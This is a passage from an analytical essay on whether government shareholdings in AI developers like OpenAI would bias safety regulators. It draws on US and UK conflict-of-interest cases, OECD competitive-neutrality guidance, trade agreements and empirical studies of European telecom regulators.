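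The justices held that the official was more like a prosecutor than a judge. If a company disputed a fine, an administrative law judge whose office got none of the money would consider the case from the start. Prosecutors must also serve the public, but the Constitution requires less neutrality from them than from judges.

The gain was also remote. The law fixed the official's salary, and penalties came to less than 1% of the agency's budget. Each year at issue, the agency returned more money to the Treasury than it collected in penalties, so it had little need for the income. The national office decided where the penalties went, and a regional official couldn't count on getting any of the money back.

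The justices left open whether they would be stricter if a financial incentive encouraged the prosecution of particular people and not just more zealous enforcement in general. Government ownership of shares in a single AI developer could raise this question, because the government would have a reason to be harder on that developer's competitors.

Under these two cases, whether the state's shareholding creates a conflict of interest depends largely on who is responsible for the shares. If the Commerce Secretary was responsible for the value of a stake in OpenAI and also decided when OpenAI could release models, he would be in much the same position as Monroeville's mayor. If a separate safety agency made those decisions on a budget from Congress, and dividends went to the Treasury, the agency's officials would be more like the one in *Marshall*. The sums are also small relative to federal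 revenue. If OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the loss on a 5% stake would equal less than 0.01% of the roughly $5 trillion the federal government collects each year.

But both cases involved people the state had punished. A government with shares in OpenAI would be more likely to treat the company too leniently, and a hospital that later suffered an attack would have had no hearing at which to object to that leniency. American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, so a conflict of this kind could be serious without being unlawful.

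### An airfield at Alconbury

The British case is closer to a shareholding, because the government stood to profit from a private company's project. The Ministry of Defence owned a disused airfield of more than 1,000 acres at Alconbury, in eastern England. A developer wanted to turn it into a national distribution centre and agreed to pay the ministry a sum if the project got planning permission, and later a share of the profits. The local council refused permission and the developer appealed. An inspector would normally have decided the appeal, but the Environment Secretary took it over because of the project's importance, so one minister would decide whether another minister's department got paid.

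Local residents argued that this violated Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles people to an independent and impartial tribunal when the state determines their civil rights. The government's lawyer replied that a department could give conflicting tasks to different people. He added that the Environment Secretary did not share the Ministry of Defence's outlook, and that the ministry's financial interest was public, not private.

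In December 2000, the England and Wales High Court rejected the idea that separate staff would solve the problem. The judges asked how an official could guarantee impartiality when her superiors, including the minister, were not impartial. They cited an Austrian case in which three civil servants sat on an authority that had to approve a land purchase, while their superior was one of the parties. The law guaranteed the civil servants' independence, but the European Court of Human Rights held that people could legitimately doubt it.

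The High Court objected mainly that the Environment Secretary would be judging cases in which his own policy was at issue, and it treated the government's financial interest in the airfield as an added factor. It found the process incompatible with Article 6, although it admitted that the system had generally worked well.

The government appealed directly to the country's highest court, the House of Lords, which unanimously reversed the decision in May 2001 in *R (Alconbury Developments Ltd) v Secretary of State for the Environment*. As the law firm CMS explains in *Human rights: the Alconbury decision*, a minister who decides on policy does not have to be independent and impartial, as long as courts can check that the decision is lawful and fair. A financial interest might be grounds for challenging the eventual decision, but it does not prevent the minister from making it.

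The five judges saw planning decisions as fundamentally different from trials. *Power to call in is administrative in nature*, a summary of the case, quotes a passage describing the minister's power as one "delegated by the people as a whole to decide what the public interest requires". Lord Nolan thought it would be "profoundly undemocratic" to transfer such decisions to an independent body that did not answer to voters.

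A decision to delay an AI model is more like a planning decision than a traffic trial. Somebody has to weigh the risk of cyberattacks against the value of a useful product, and there is a respectable argument that elected politicians should do this. British courts would probably let a minister decide about a developer in which the state held shares. But Lord Nolan objected only to taking the decision away from the minister. A government could leave the decision with the minister and move the shares elsewhere, which would satisfy the OECD without reducing democratic control over safety.

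### The argument in four premises

The cases deal with particular legal rights, and a state's shareholding may be worrying even where no one's rights are at stake. The general argument has four premises:

1. The state gains when the company does well.
2. The gain reaches the people who regulate the company.
3. It can alter their decisions.
4. Their other duties and outside checks do not cancel its effect.

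State ownership creates a serious risk of bias if all of these conditions are true; otherwise, the conflict may be mostly theoretical.

The state's gain is the easiest to establish, since any shareholder gains when its shares rise in value. But the state also pays for some of the damage a dangerous model causes. After a cyberattack on hospitals, for example, the government may have to pay for emergency care, police work and repairs, none of which a private investor would pay for directly. A finance ministry that counted these costs might prefer to delay the model's release. However, it may overlook them, because the shares have a price and the cost of an attack that hasn't happened isn't recorded in any account.

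The gain also depends on which companies the state owns. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) discusses Altman's plan for equal stakes in the leading developers. Under that plan, the state would gain little when customers moved from one developer to another, but it would still lose money if a safety rule slowed them all down.

### How the gain reaches regulators

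Money probably has little influence on most individual regulators. An official who approves a launch doesn't get a raise when OpenAI's value goes up, and her agency doesn't get a bigger budget unless it keeps the dividends. The temptation is greater for a minister or president, who is responsible for the whole budget. The revenue share on Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China is an unusually direct case, because each licence brings the government money.

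Political credit may matter more. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes. A president who has promised the public a profit from particular companies has a personal reason to want them to succeed, and his officials know it. If OpenAI were the only company to hand over shares, the success of the president's policy would depend largely on OpenAI.

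Politicians also fear visible losses. Suppose the government bought shares at $100 and they fell to $70 after a safety order. Opponents could calculate the loss to taxpayers that same afternoon. If the order had prevented an attack, the public would have nothing to see. Even a minister who cared equally about both outcomes would expect more blame for the fall in the share price than credit for preventing the attack.

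Information from the officials who manage the state's shares can influence even a regulator who has no interest in money or politics. Those officials would talk to OpenAI's executives about launch dates, cash needs and nervous investors. Even if everything they passed on to the regulator were true, she would know in detail how a delay would hurt OpenAI and much less about how an early release might hurt other people. The state's plans as an investor could also affect the timing of her decisions. If she knew that the Treasury meant to sell its shares in March, she might put off announcing a security flaw until April.

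Separate teams would reduce these influences, but two teams in the same department would still report to the same minister. The High Court raised this objection in the Alconbury case.

### Corporate tax and the cost of a delay

One objection is that the state already shares in every company's profits through corporate tax. If this does not corrupt regulators, it is not obvious why a small shareholding should. The US federal rate is 21%. A 10% shareholder owns a tenth of what is left after tax, or 7.9% of the profit before tax. The government's stake in OpenAI would have to exceed about 27% for its share of the profits to be larger than the tax.

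A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a safety agency is considering a delay that would reduce a developer's pre-tax profits by *L*. An impartial official would weigh the full loss, because it is a real cost, against the harm the delay might prevent. But the government bears some of the loss. If the tax rate is *t* and the government owns a fraction *k* of the company, it loses *tL* in tax and *k*(1 − *t*)*L* as a shareholder.

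Now suppose that the official gives public revenue an extra weight, *m*. If *m* is 0.3, she treats a dollar lost by the government as 30 cents worse than a dollar lost by a private investor. Economists sometimes use a weight like this because the government may have to replace the money with taxes that discourage work or investment. (A safety regulator with no responsibility for the budget should arguably set it at zero.) The company's loss then counts as

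*L*(1 + *m*(*t* + *k*(1 − *t*))).

The table uses a loss of $4 billion, a tax rate of 21% and an extra weight of 0.3. The last column gives the probability of disaster above which the official would choose the delay, assuming that the disaster would cost the public $200 billion and that the delay would prevent it. Apart from the tax rate, the numbers are illustrative.

| Government's stake | Lost tax | Loss as shareholder | The company's loss counts as | Probability needed to justify a delay |
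|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.84 billion | $0 | $4.25 billion | 2.13% |
| 10% | $0.84 billion | $0.32 billion | $4.35 billion | 2.17% |
| 50% | $0.84 billion | $1.58 billion | $4.73 billion | 2.36% |

On revenue alone, then, a 10% stake changes the decision only if the probability of disaster is between 2.13% and 2.17%. A 50% stake has a larger effect, but it too matters only when the decision is fairly close. If the probability were 5%, the official would delay the model in every row of the table.

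The calculation probably understates the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of an AI disaster to a hundredth of a percentage point. If one expert says 1% and another says 4%, an official who would like to approve the release can believe the first expert. She doesn't have to give revenue any extra weight to do this, and she may not notice she is doing it. A small interest could therefore have a larger effect where the evidence is vague, as it often is with new models.

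The formula also leaves out politics. Suppose a minister counts each dollar of lost share value as an extra $5 because newspapers will report the loss, and still gives tax revenue the old weight of 0.3. With a 10% stake, the company's loss then counts as about $5.8 billion, and the minister will accept the delay only if the chance of disaster is at least 2.9%. The $5 figure is invented, but it shows that fear of embarrassment could affect the decision much more than the revenue itself.

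Shares should be treated differently from tax, partly because they can embarrass ministers. A minister who chose to invest in a company may be blamed when its shares fall, but nobody blames a minister when a company pays less tax than it might have. Tax also covers the whole industry, so if a regulatory delay sends OpenAI's customers to Anthropic, the government can tax the profits Anthropic makes from them. And a young company may pay no corporate tax for years while it makes losses, even though its shares can be worth billions and lose value overnight.

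So the tax objection is partly right. A small shareholding doesn't give the state a wholly new financial motive, but the objection doesn't address the political motives or the case where the state holds a stake in only one competitor.

### Duties and outside checks

Regulators have legal duties, and many would resent any suggestion that they might protect the state's investments. Their careers are also at stake, since an official who approved a model that then caused a disaster could expect harsh questioning in Congress. These motives are strongest when the danger is well known and the decision is easy to trace to one person, and weaker when the harm might come years later or from a combination of models.

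Courts can provide another check, which the House of Lords relied on in the Alconbury case. But judges who review such a decision mostly ask whether it was lawful, rational and fair. They don't ask whether they would have made the same decision. If they quash it, the matter usually goes back to the same minister, as the High Court noted. Review is also difficult where the government acts informally, as it did over GPT-5.6 Sol, because a judge has no published criteria to apply.

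The Supreme Court took a stricter view of later remedies in *Ward*. The village argued that the defendant could have a completely new trial before another judge. The majority replied that he was entitled to a neutral judge the first time, and that the chance of a reversal would not necessarily reduce the mayor's incentive to convict. The argument is stronger for an AI developer, because competitors could win its customers while it waits for a ruling. If a court ruled in November that the government should not have delayed a model in June, they would have had five months to do so.

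Journalists and legislators can notice favouritism after an official acts, but a regulator may also favour a state-owned company by not acting. She may decide not to open an investigation or not to ask for another week of tests, and such decisions often leave no record. Outside checks should therefore work reasonably well against a crude order to help the company, but they are less likely to catch an official who resolves every doubtful question in its favour. Only evidence from actual decisions can show how common this is.

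### Officials who are too strict

A conflict of interest can also make officials too strict with a company the state partly owns. A regulator who knows that everybody suspects her of favouring OpenAI may delay its next model for longer than she would delay a similar one from another company, to prove that she is impartial. This would also be bias, although it would look like integrity, and it would harm OpenAI's other shareholders and its customers.

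Owning shares in a developer does not always give the state a financial reason to be lenient. If the government owned 10% of a developer and fined it $100 million, it would lose about $10 million as a shareholder but receive the whole fine, for a net gain of about $90 million. A small stake therefore does little to protect the developer from a government that wants to look tough and collect some money.

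Overcorrection seems most likely in public decisions that cost the company fairly little, such as a fine after a minor data leak. Leniency seems more likely when a strict decision would cost the company a lot and few people would notice a mild one, such as when officials decide how thoroughly to test a model before release. The same regulator could make both mistakes, announcing a large fine in the spring and skipping a difficult test in the autumn. The mistakes would not offset each other, because the fine would not reveal the flaw that the test might have found.

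## Equal treatment of the firms the state does not own

A government that owned part of OpenAI could help the company by regulating it leniently or by being strict with its competitor Anthropic. Strictness toward a competitor is harder to criticise because it looks like concern for safety. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House when OpenAI's talks about one became public in July 2026.

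### What competitive neutrality means

*Competitive neutrality* is the principle that no company should gain or lose an advantage in the market because of who owns it. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Competitive Neutrality* (2021) defines it more broadly, also ruling out favouring companies because of their nationality, location or legal form. Only "undue" advantages count, so it is not a breach if OpenAI wins customers because its model is better.

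A regulator can treat firms differently and still be neutral. The OECD's *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit*, a guide to putting the recommendation into practice, gives an example from Czechia. A 2016 law there required retailers to register each sale electronically and send the payment details to the tax authorities. Online shops often did not have these details until delivery, so the government let them report later. Similarly, a safety agency could spend four weeks testing a model that is good at hacking and two days testing a translation model. This would be neutral as long as the agency also spent four weeks on any model with similar hacking ability from the developer the state partly owned.

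A rule that never mentions ownership can still favour one company. If a new safety test applied only to models released after 1 January, a developer that released its model in December would avoid it. The OECD gives a similar example from the Philippines, where new applicants could not get licences for trucks above a certain age but existing operators could renew theirs.

Competitive neutrality also differs from *technology neutrality*, the principle that rules should not favour one technical method over another. A government might set stricter tests for models that anyone can download, because it cannot recall them after release. This rule would treat two technologies differently, regardless of who owns the developers. But if the government owned part of a company that never releases its models for download, the rule would also help the government's own investment. In Brazil, a proposed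 rule would have required satellite television companies, but not cable companies, to install a new kind of set-top box in their customers' homes. The telecoms regulator decided against the rule because it would have distorted competition.

### When profit moves between competitors

Suppose a regulator delays one of Anthropic's models and $3 billion of pre-tax profit moves from Anthropic to OpenAI. If both companies pay 21% tax, the government loses $0.63 billion in tax from Anthropic and collects the same amount from OpenAI, so its tax revenue doesn't change. But if the government owns 10% of OpenAI, it gains a tenth of the $2.37 billion left after tax, or about $0.24 billion.

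In general, if *S* is the profit that moves and *t* is the tax rate, the state gains

(*k*₁ − *k*₂)(1 − *t*)*S*,

where *k*₁ is its share of the company that gains and *k*₂ is its share of the company that loses. The formula assumes that both companies pay the same tax to the same government. The table also shows what happens when they don't.

| Situation | Change in tax | Change as shareholder | Total |
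|---|---|---|---|
| The state owns neither company | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It owns 10% of the company that gains | $0 | +$0.24 billion | +$0.24 billion |
| It owns 10% of both | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It owns 10% of the company that gains, which is still making losses and pays no tax | −$0.63 billion | +$0.30 billion | −$0.33 billion |
| It owns 10% of the company that gains, and the other company pays its tax abroad | +$0.63 billion | +$0.24 billion | +$0.87 billion |

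The state already has a financial motive to regulate firms leniently because it taxes their profits, and a small stake only adds to that motive. But when profit moves between two domestic firms that pay the same tax, the state's revenue doesn't change, so it has no financial reason to favor either firm until it buys shares in one of them.

The fourth row is a partial defence of stakes in young companies. If customers left a profitable competitor for a developer that paid no tax, a finance ministry would lose money that year, although it might recover some of the tax later. The last row shows that a government has a reason to favour domestic companies over foreign ones even if it owns no shares.

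A gain of $0.24 billion is tiny for the US government. But if investors expected the profit to move to OpenAI permanently and valued the company at 25 times its yearly profit, the government's stake would rise in value by nearly $6 billion. These figures exclude the loss to customers who preferred Anthropic's product. The public might not be safer, since some of those customers would switch to a model that was no less dangerous.

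### What the OECD asks of governments

Ministers from the OECD countries adopted the recommendation in May 2021. Like the Guidelines on state-owned enterprises, it is not legally binding, but it covers many more companies. It applies to anyone who offers goods or services on a market, including when a government treats two private companies unequally. A passive 5% government stake in OpenAI would probably fall outside the Guidelines, but Anthropic could still cite the recommendation if the government favoured OpenAI.

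The OECD wants regulators to enforce their rules on every company with equal rigour, similar deadlines and equal transparency. Regulators should publish their decisions so that competitors can check how they apply the rules. They should not exempt a company from a licence because of who owns it. Greece used to let marinas run by a state-owned company skip some of the plans and checks that private marinas needed for a licence, but ended this in 2014 after an OECD review.

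No company should regulate a market in which it competes. In Latvia, the state-owned Road Traffic Safety Directorate accredited vehicle inspection companies and monitored their compliance while owning shares in them. The competition authority found that this restricted market entry, and the government had the directorate sell its shares. The OECD cites an estimate by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development that state-owned firms have regulatory powers in about a fifth of the countries where the bank works.

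When a state lends to a company or invests in it, the OECD advises checking whether the company gets better terms than the market would offer. The European Union's version of this test is the *market economy operator principle*, under which public money gives a company no advantage if a private investor would have accepted the same terms. According to the OECD, officials can show that the terms pass this test by investing alongside private investors who take a significant share on equal terms, by holding a competitive tender, or by comparing the price or expected return with those of similar private deals. If the state lent a developer $10 billion at 4% when banks would charge 7%, the advantage would be worth $300 million a year.

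If OpenAI gave the government shares for nothing, the deal itself would not be a subsidy, but banks might lend to the company more cheaply because they expected the government to rescue it. *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2021), an OECD brief on industrial producers, reports that companies with more than 25% government investment benefited relatively more from loans and equity on non-market terms. The brief covers industries such as aluminium and cement, so it is only weak evidence about a 5% stake in a software company.

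Public buyers should treat bidders alike whoever owns them, and award contracts to state-owned firms without a tender only in exceptional cases. The details of a tender can matter as much as the formal rules. The same Latvian directorate bought car number plates through a tender that required bidders to make and deliver plates within 30 minutes. Only the existing supplier could do this, because it rented space in the directorate's building. After the directorate relaxed the conditions, the supplier won again, but at about a third of its earlier price, according to the OECD.

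The OECD allows exceptions for important public goals, provided that governments explain them publicly and keep them narrow. Governments will often have grounds for an exception in AI, since national security can justify unusual treatment of almost any developer. The requirement that exceptions be narrow is therefore more useful than the requirement that they serve an important goal.

### Why a state-owned firm might raise its rivals' costs

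Besides being favoured by the regulator, a state-owned company can itself work against its competitors. *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* (Sappington and Sidak, 2003) showed that such a company may have a stronger reason than a private one to harm its rivals, even though it is under less pressure to make a profit.

Their argument begins with the managers, who often like to run a large organisation and, in a state-owned company, have little to fear from a takeover. The two economists assume that such a company maximises a mixture of revenue and profit:

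*w* × revenue + (1 − *w*) × profit.

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. Since profit is revenue minus cost, the mixture equals revenue − (1 − *w*) × cost. If *w* is 0.5, the managers treat each dollar of cost as if it were 50 cents.

The state-owned company has one private competitor, which cares only about profit. Their products are similar enough that a company loses some customers to the other when it raises its price. Before the companies set prices, the state-owned company can spend money to raise its competitor's costs, for example by lobbying for a rule that is harder for the competitor to follow. The competitor then raises its price and loses some customers to the state-owned company. A private company might do the same, but the state-owned company values the new customers more because it ignores part of the cost of serving them. In the model, the less the state-owned company cares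 about profit, the more it raises its competitor's costs.

Suppose that a unit costs each company $20 to make. Each sells 100 units, minus two for every dollar of its own price and plus one for every dollar of its competitor's price. If both companies want only profit, a $1 increase in one company's unit cost is worth about $14 to the other. If a state-owned company gives revenue and profit equal weight, the same increase in its competitor's cost is worth about $17 on its own valuation, so it will spend more on lobbying to get it. (The numbers are illustrative.)

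The company could also sell below cost. If the price elasticity of demand (roughly the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%) is constant, the company does so whenever that elasticity is greater than 1/*w*, which is 2 with equal weights.

These results depend heavily on what the managers want. If they also cared about the competitor's profits, they might charge more and leave the competitor some customers. Sappington and Sidak also assume that the first small step against a competitor costs almost nothing, so the company always takes it. Large enough penalties would deter any company from doing so. They present the model as a reason to examine state-owned firms' incentives, not as a general case against state ownership.

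The argument applies poorly to a 10% stake in OpenAI, because private investors would still own 90% and want a return. But Sappington and Sidak note that some of their conclusions may apply to nonprofits and to private companies whose managers pursue goals besides profit. A developer that sells access at a loss to gain users may already behave this way without government money. A public stake might mainly make lobbying easier, since the officials who heard OpenAI's case for burdening Anthropic would also have a reason to want OpenAI to succeed.

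### Telephones and motorcycle races

European courts have dealt with a more extreme arrangement, in which a competitor decides who may enter the market. In the 1980s, Belgium's state telephone company, the RTT, ran the network under the minister responsible for telecommunications. It also sold telephones, and no one could connect a telephone from another supplier without its approval. When the retailer GB-Inno-BM sold cheap telephones that the RTT had not approved, the RTT asked a Brussels court to stop it from selling them without warning customers that they were unapproved.

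The case reached the European Court of Justice as *RTT v GB-Inno-BM* (C-18/88). The RTT argued that nobody had shown it had used its power to discriminate, but the judges rejected this defence in 1991. They held that a company has an obvious advantage if it writes the technical standards for telephones and approves its competitors' models, because it can decide at will which ones reach the market. They accepted that telephones needed safety standards, but wanted a body independent of all the competitors to apply them. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 88/301/EEC* (1988) had already ordered member states to arrange this.

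The judges applied the same reasoning to a private body in *MOTOE* (C-49/07). In February 2000 MOTOE, a Greek non-profit motorcycling association, asked for permission to hold races. The minister passed the application to ELPA, a motoring club, because Greek law required the club's consent. ELPA organised its own races and, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Case C-49/07* (2008), signed sponsorship, advertising and insurance contracts. MOTOE never got permission and sued the Greek state for compensation.

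In July 2008, the court held that Greece could not give such a power to an organisation that ran competing events unless the power was subject to restrictions, obligations and review. It made no difference that ELPA was a non-profit association. The judgment was less strict than the one about telephones, because it objected only to a competitor having an unchecked power of consent.

Neither case would settle a complaint about a government that owned 10% of a developer such as OpenAI and approved models itself, because OpenAI would not be approving Anthropic's models and European law does not bind the US government. The comparison would be much closer if a government that lacked engineers asked OpenAI to design or run the safety tests for the whole industry. OpenAI could then choose tests that its own models were likely to pass, and it would learn about its competitors' products before release.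 As the Greek case shows, this would be a problem even if the state owned no part of OpenAI.

### Trade rules on impartial regulation

Some trade agreements require regulators to be impartial. One of the oldest is the telecoms Reference Paper of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a set of principles from the 1990s, when many countries were opening state telephone monopolies to competition. A regulator must be separate from every supplier of basic telecoms services and must treat all market participants impartially. If a country requires a licence, it must publish the criteria and the time a decision normally takes, and give rejected applicants the reasons if they ask. The principles bind only the governments that accepted them in their WTO commitments, as Tuthill explains in a paper on the WTO's telecoms rules.

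Separate telecoms regulators became common in this period. The ITU, the United Nations' telecoms agency, reported 101 by the end of 2000 and expected more than 120 a year later. The Reference Paper does not require a government to sell its telephone company. It requires the regulator to be separate from the supplier but not from the ministry that owns the supplier, so a ministry could own a telephone company and still have considerable influence over the regulator.

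The *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2018), or CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, imposes a broader duty. Governments must ensure that any agency regulating a state-owned enterprise uses its discretion impartially toward all the companies it regulates. A footnote adds that impartiality is judged by the agency's pattern or practice, so one suspicious delay would probably not be enough to show a breach. This is a serious limitation in the AI industry, where each developer launches only a few major models a year.

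The CPTPP also defines state-owned enterprises narrowly. According to the Government of Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, a company qualifies only if a government directly owns more than 50% of the shares, controls more than 50% of the votes through its ownership, or can appoint most of the board. A 10% stake in OpenAI would not meet this definition. Neither would exactly half the shares, as in Sanders's bill, unless the government also controlled more than half the votes or could appoint most of the directors.

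The United States left the original Pacific agreement in 2017, so the CPTPP doesn't bind it. Its agreement with Mexico and Canada, the USMCA, contains a similar duty and also covers companies that a government controls through a minority stake, though a passive 10% stake would not normally give the government control. The USMCA also bans some subsidies to state-owned firms outright, including support for an insolvent firm that has no restructuring plan, as the OECD notes.

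In other agreements, coverage depends less on the size of the state's stake. The European Union's agreement with New Zealand also covers companies to which a government has granted special rights or privileges (the text is in *State-Owned Enterprises*, from New Zealand's foreign ministry, MFAT). A developer with no public shareholder might be covered if a government gave it the sole right to offer some service.

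| Rule | Companies covered | State stake needed | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation of 2021 | Any company that sells goods or services | None | Nobody; it is not binding |
| European rulings on telephones and races | Companies with public backing or special rights that also approve their competitors | None | National and European courts, including at a competitor's request |
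| WTO telecoms Reference Paper | Telecoms companies in countries that accepted it | None | Other WTO governments |
| CPTPP | State-owned firms and the companies regulated alongside them | More than 50% of shares or votes, or the power to appoint most of the board | Other member governments |

Anthropic could not start a WTO or CPTPP case itself. It would have to persuade a foreign government to complain on its behalf, and that government would probably care more about its other disputes with the United States. In practice, a competitor would have to rely on domestic law, and its chances would depend on how much it could find out.

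### Licences and safety tests

The executive order of June 2026 bars a mandatory licence for AI models. If Congress later created such a licence with published criteria, a competitor the state does not own could see what the agency said it looked for, how long each application took and which ones succeeded. The competitor could ask a court to overturn a refusal if the agency had treated a similar application differently without a good reason.

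The evidence might still be weak. Suppose the agency took an average of 10 days to approve three OpenAI models and 25 days to approve three from Anthropic. Anthropic would suspect favouritism, but its reviews might have taken longer because its models were better at hacking or because it sent its documents late. To find out, a court would need OpenAI's files, which would contain trade secrets.

A developer could see its own safety test results but usually not the full results of its competitors. It could check whether the agency had published the tests, the pass marks and the time allowed for each model, but it would have more trouble judging how much effort the testers had made. One team might spend a week looking for ways around a model's safeguards while another stopped after an afternoon, and both might report that they had followed the standard procedure.

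Competitors in this industry have an unusual ability to check the agency's work. Once OpenAI released a model, Anthropic could pay for access and run the published tests. If the model failed a test that had kept one of Anthropic's models off the market, this would be fairly strong evidence of unequal treatment. OpenAI could reply that it had changed the model since the official test, or that Anthropic's engineers had tried harder than the agency's, so the agency would need to keep a record of exactly what it tested. The agency would also have a reason to be careful if it knew competitors could repeat its tests.

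### Export permits

Competitors can see less of export decisions. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential and exempts export control decisions from the usual form of judicial review, though a company can still argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A developer whose own application had waited for three months might learn of a competitor's approval only from a customer or a stock market filing.

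General restrictions are easier to notice. When the export controls of June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, everyone could see that OpenAI's were still on sale. But a government that owned part of OpenAI could attribute the difference in treatment to secret intelligence, and Anthropic would have little chance of checking that claim.

The revenue share that Nvidia and AMD pay on chip sales to China raises a similar problem, even though it gives the government no shares. If both companies pay 15%, the government earns the same amount whichever of them makes a sale. But if a third chipmaker had permission to sell in China and did not pay, the government would gain $150 million whenever $1 billion of sales moved from that company to Nvidia. If the government published the terms, the third company could compare them and ask why it had received fewer permits.

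### Public contracts

A company that competes for government contracts usually has more information and better remedies. In an ordinary US federal tender, it can read the requirements before it bids. If it loses, it can normally ask for an explanation and protest to the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog that generally has 100 days to decide. It can also go to court.

The state would normally gain little financially from choosing a company it partly owns. If a contract brought OpenAI $200 million in pre-tax profit, a government with a 10% stake would gain about $16 million as a shareholder. It would collect the same tax whichever company won, provided their profits and tax rates were the same. Officials who wanted to save public money would therefore choose Anthropic if its bid was just as good and $50 million cheaper.

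The greater danger is a requirement that only one company can meet, like the 30-minute deadline for Latvian number plates. An agency might ask for experience with a system that only OpenAI had installed, or for a security certificate that took a year to obtain. Anthropic could see such a condition in the tender documents and challenge it before the deadline for bids. A challenge would be harder if the agency bought the software without a tender or excluded Anthropic on security grounds, as in its dispute with the Pentagon. The OECD accepts that defence purchases may need separate rules, and military agencies are among the customers that AI developers most want.

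### State-funded computing

Governments also give companies and researchers access to computers that the public has paid for. Time on these machines is scarce, so the problem is rather like allocating radio frequencies, which the WTO's telecoms principles also cover. If a state lets a developer use 10,000 AI chips around the clock at $1 an hour each when the market price is $2.50, the developer saves about $131 million a year. (The prices are again illustrative.)

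To check for favouritism, a competitor would need to know who could apply, how officials ranked the applications, how many hours each company received and what it paid. If the government published only the winners' names, the discount could stay hidden. Governments have often been reluctant to disclose such support. The share of WTO members that reported their subsidies to the organisation fell from 75% in 1995 to 35% in 2021, according to figures the OECD cites.

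The chance of a successful challenge depends on the country. In the European Union, a competitor can complain to the European Commission that cheap computing is unlawful state aid. The United Kingdom publishes a database of subsidies, and a competitor can ask a specialist tribunal to review an award. The United States has no general law of this kind, so a developer that was refused computing time would have to show that officials had broken the programme's rules or violated the Constitution. If Congress had let the officials choose whichever project they thought best for the country, the developer would probably lose.

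## Evidence on whether regulators favour state-owned firms

A developer that lost a permit or contract to a state-backed competitor could rarely prove favouritism from its own case. Researchers have a better chance because they can compare many decisions across companies, countries and years. The most direct study, of European telephone companies around 2000, found that regulators treated companies their governments owned more favourably, mainly where the regulator had little independence from ministers. Studies of other utilities and of pollution are harder to interpret, and no one has tested the best-known American suspicion of favouritism, which concerns General Motors.

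### What telephone companies charged their rivals

When a customer of a new telephone company calls someone on the old company's network, the new company pays the old one a fee for each minute. A high fee protects the old company from competition. The economist Martin Cave estimated that a new company might at first spend half its revenue on these fees, so a change of a few percent in the fee could decide whether it made a profit.

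*The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) compares these fees from 1997 to 2003 in the 15 countries that then made up the European Union. It uses 101 observations, each for one country in one year. Many of the governments still owned all or part of their country's old telephone company, and national regulators had the final say over the fees.

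European law required the fees to reflect costs, but they followed costs only loosely. The average fee fell from 1.45 eurocents a minute in 1998 to 0.71 in 2003, and changes in technology, wages and productivity did not explain the fall. Densely populated countries, where networks are cheaper to run, did not have clearly lower fees. Experts disagreed about how to calculate the cost of a call and how much profit to allow on top. A regulator who wanted to help the old company could therefore choose a generous method and defend it on economic grounds.

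Edwards and Waverman scored each regulator's formal independence from 0 to 12. A regulator got up to one point for each of 12 features, such as fixed terms for its members or a budget that did not come from the government. The average score was about 6.5. They then estimated how the fee varied with the state's share of the telephone company and with the regulator's score, allowing for the year and for how much of the population lived in cities. In their preferred version of the basic calculation, a company that the state owned outright could charge more than a fully private one by

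1.757 − 0.199 × (independence score)

eurocents a minute. With an average regulator, the difference was 0.46 eurocents, which is large beside an average fee of 1.07. A competitor that sent a billion minutes a year to the old network would have paid about €4.6 million more. Each extra point of independence reduced the difference by about 0.2 eurocents, so it disappeared at a score of about 8.8.

Where the state had sold all its shares, the regulator's independence made no measurable difference to the fee. This is probably the most informative result in the study, because if independent regulators simply preferred low fees, they should have set them for private companies too. The pattern makes more sense if governments that wanted to protect their shares were putting pressure on regulators.

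The formula can give implausible estimates for unusual countries. In 1998 Austria owned its whole telephone company and its regulator scored only 1.5, so the formula attributes 1.46 eurocents of Austria's 1.82-eurocent fee to state ownership. This implies that the fee would have been 0.36 eurocents without state ownership, far below the lowest fee in the data for that year, Britain's 0.58.

A country's formal independence score may also reflect its politics. Governments with a reputation for meddling might give their regulators strong legal protection to reassure investors, while countries with a tradition of leaving regulators alone might not bother. Britain, for example, scored only 5.75, although most experts considered its regulator the most independent in Europe. Edwards and Waverman tried to correct for this by sorting the observations into thirds by score and using each observation's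 third to predict its score. The estimated advantage of full state ownership under an average regulator was then 0.38 eurocents. The correction is only partial, because the politics that shape a country's score also help to determine which third it falls into.

The study's main weakness is that its result on ownership comes largely from comparing different countries, and those that kept their shares may have differed from the others in ways the data do not capture. A better test would follow each country as it sold its shares. Edwards and Waverman ran a test like this and found that more regulatory independence still went with lower fees, but they report no such result for ownership. The fee fell by 62% in Ireland, which went from owning 80% of its telephone company in 1998 to owning none of it in 2003, but it also fell by 63% in Luxembourg, which kept all its shares.

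An earlier study by Bauer (2003), which Edwards and Waverman describe, covered the same 15 countries, but only for 2000. It also found higher fees where the state owned more of the company, but no sign that an independent regulator reduced the difference. With only 15 observations, Bauer could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence that independence helps therefore comes mainly from Edwards and Waverman.

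### What investors paid for utilities

If regulators favour companies the state partly owns, investors should pay more for those companies. Bortolotti, Cambini and Rondi (2013), in *Reluctant regulation*, tested this on 88 listed utilities and transport operators in the European Union from 1994 to 2005. They measured how highly investors valued each company by its market-to-book ratio, which is roughly the market value of its shares plus its debts, divided by the value of its assets in the accounts. The ratio averaged 1.39.

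The title refers to governments that set up an officially independent agency but continue to influence it. The three economists compared companies before and after such an agency took over from a ministry. Before the change, companies in which the state controlled at least 30% of the votes were worth less, relative to their assets, than companies under private control. In the three years after it, they were worth about 15% more.

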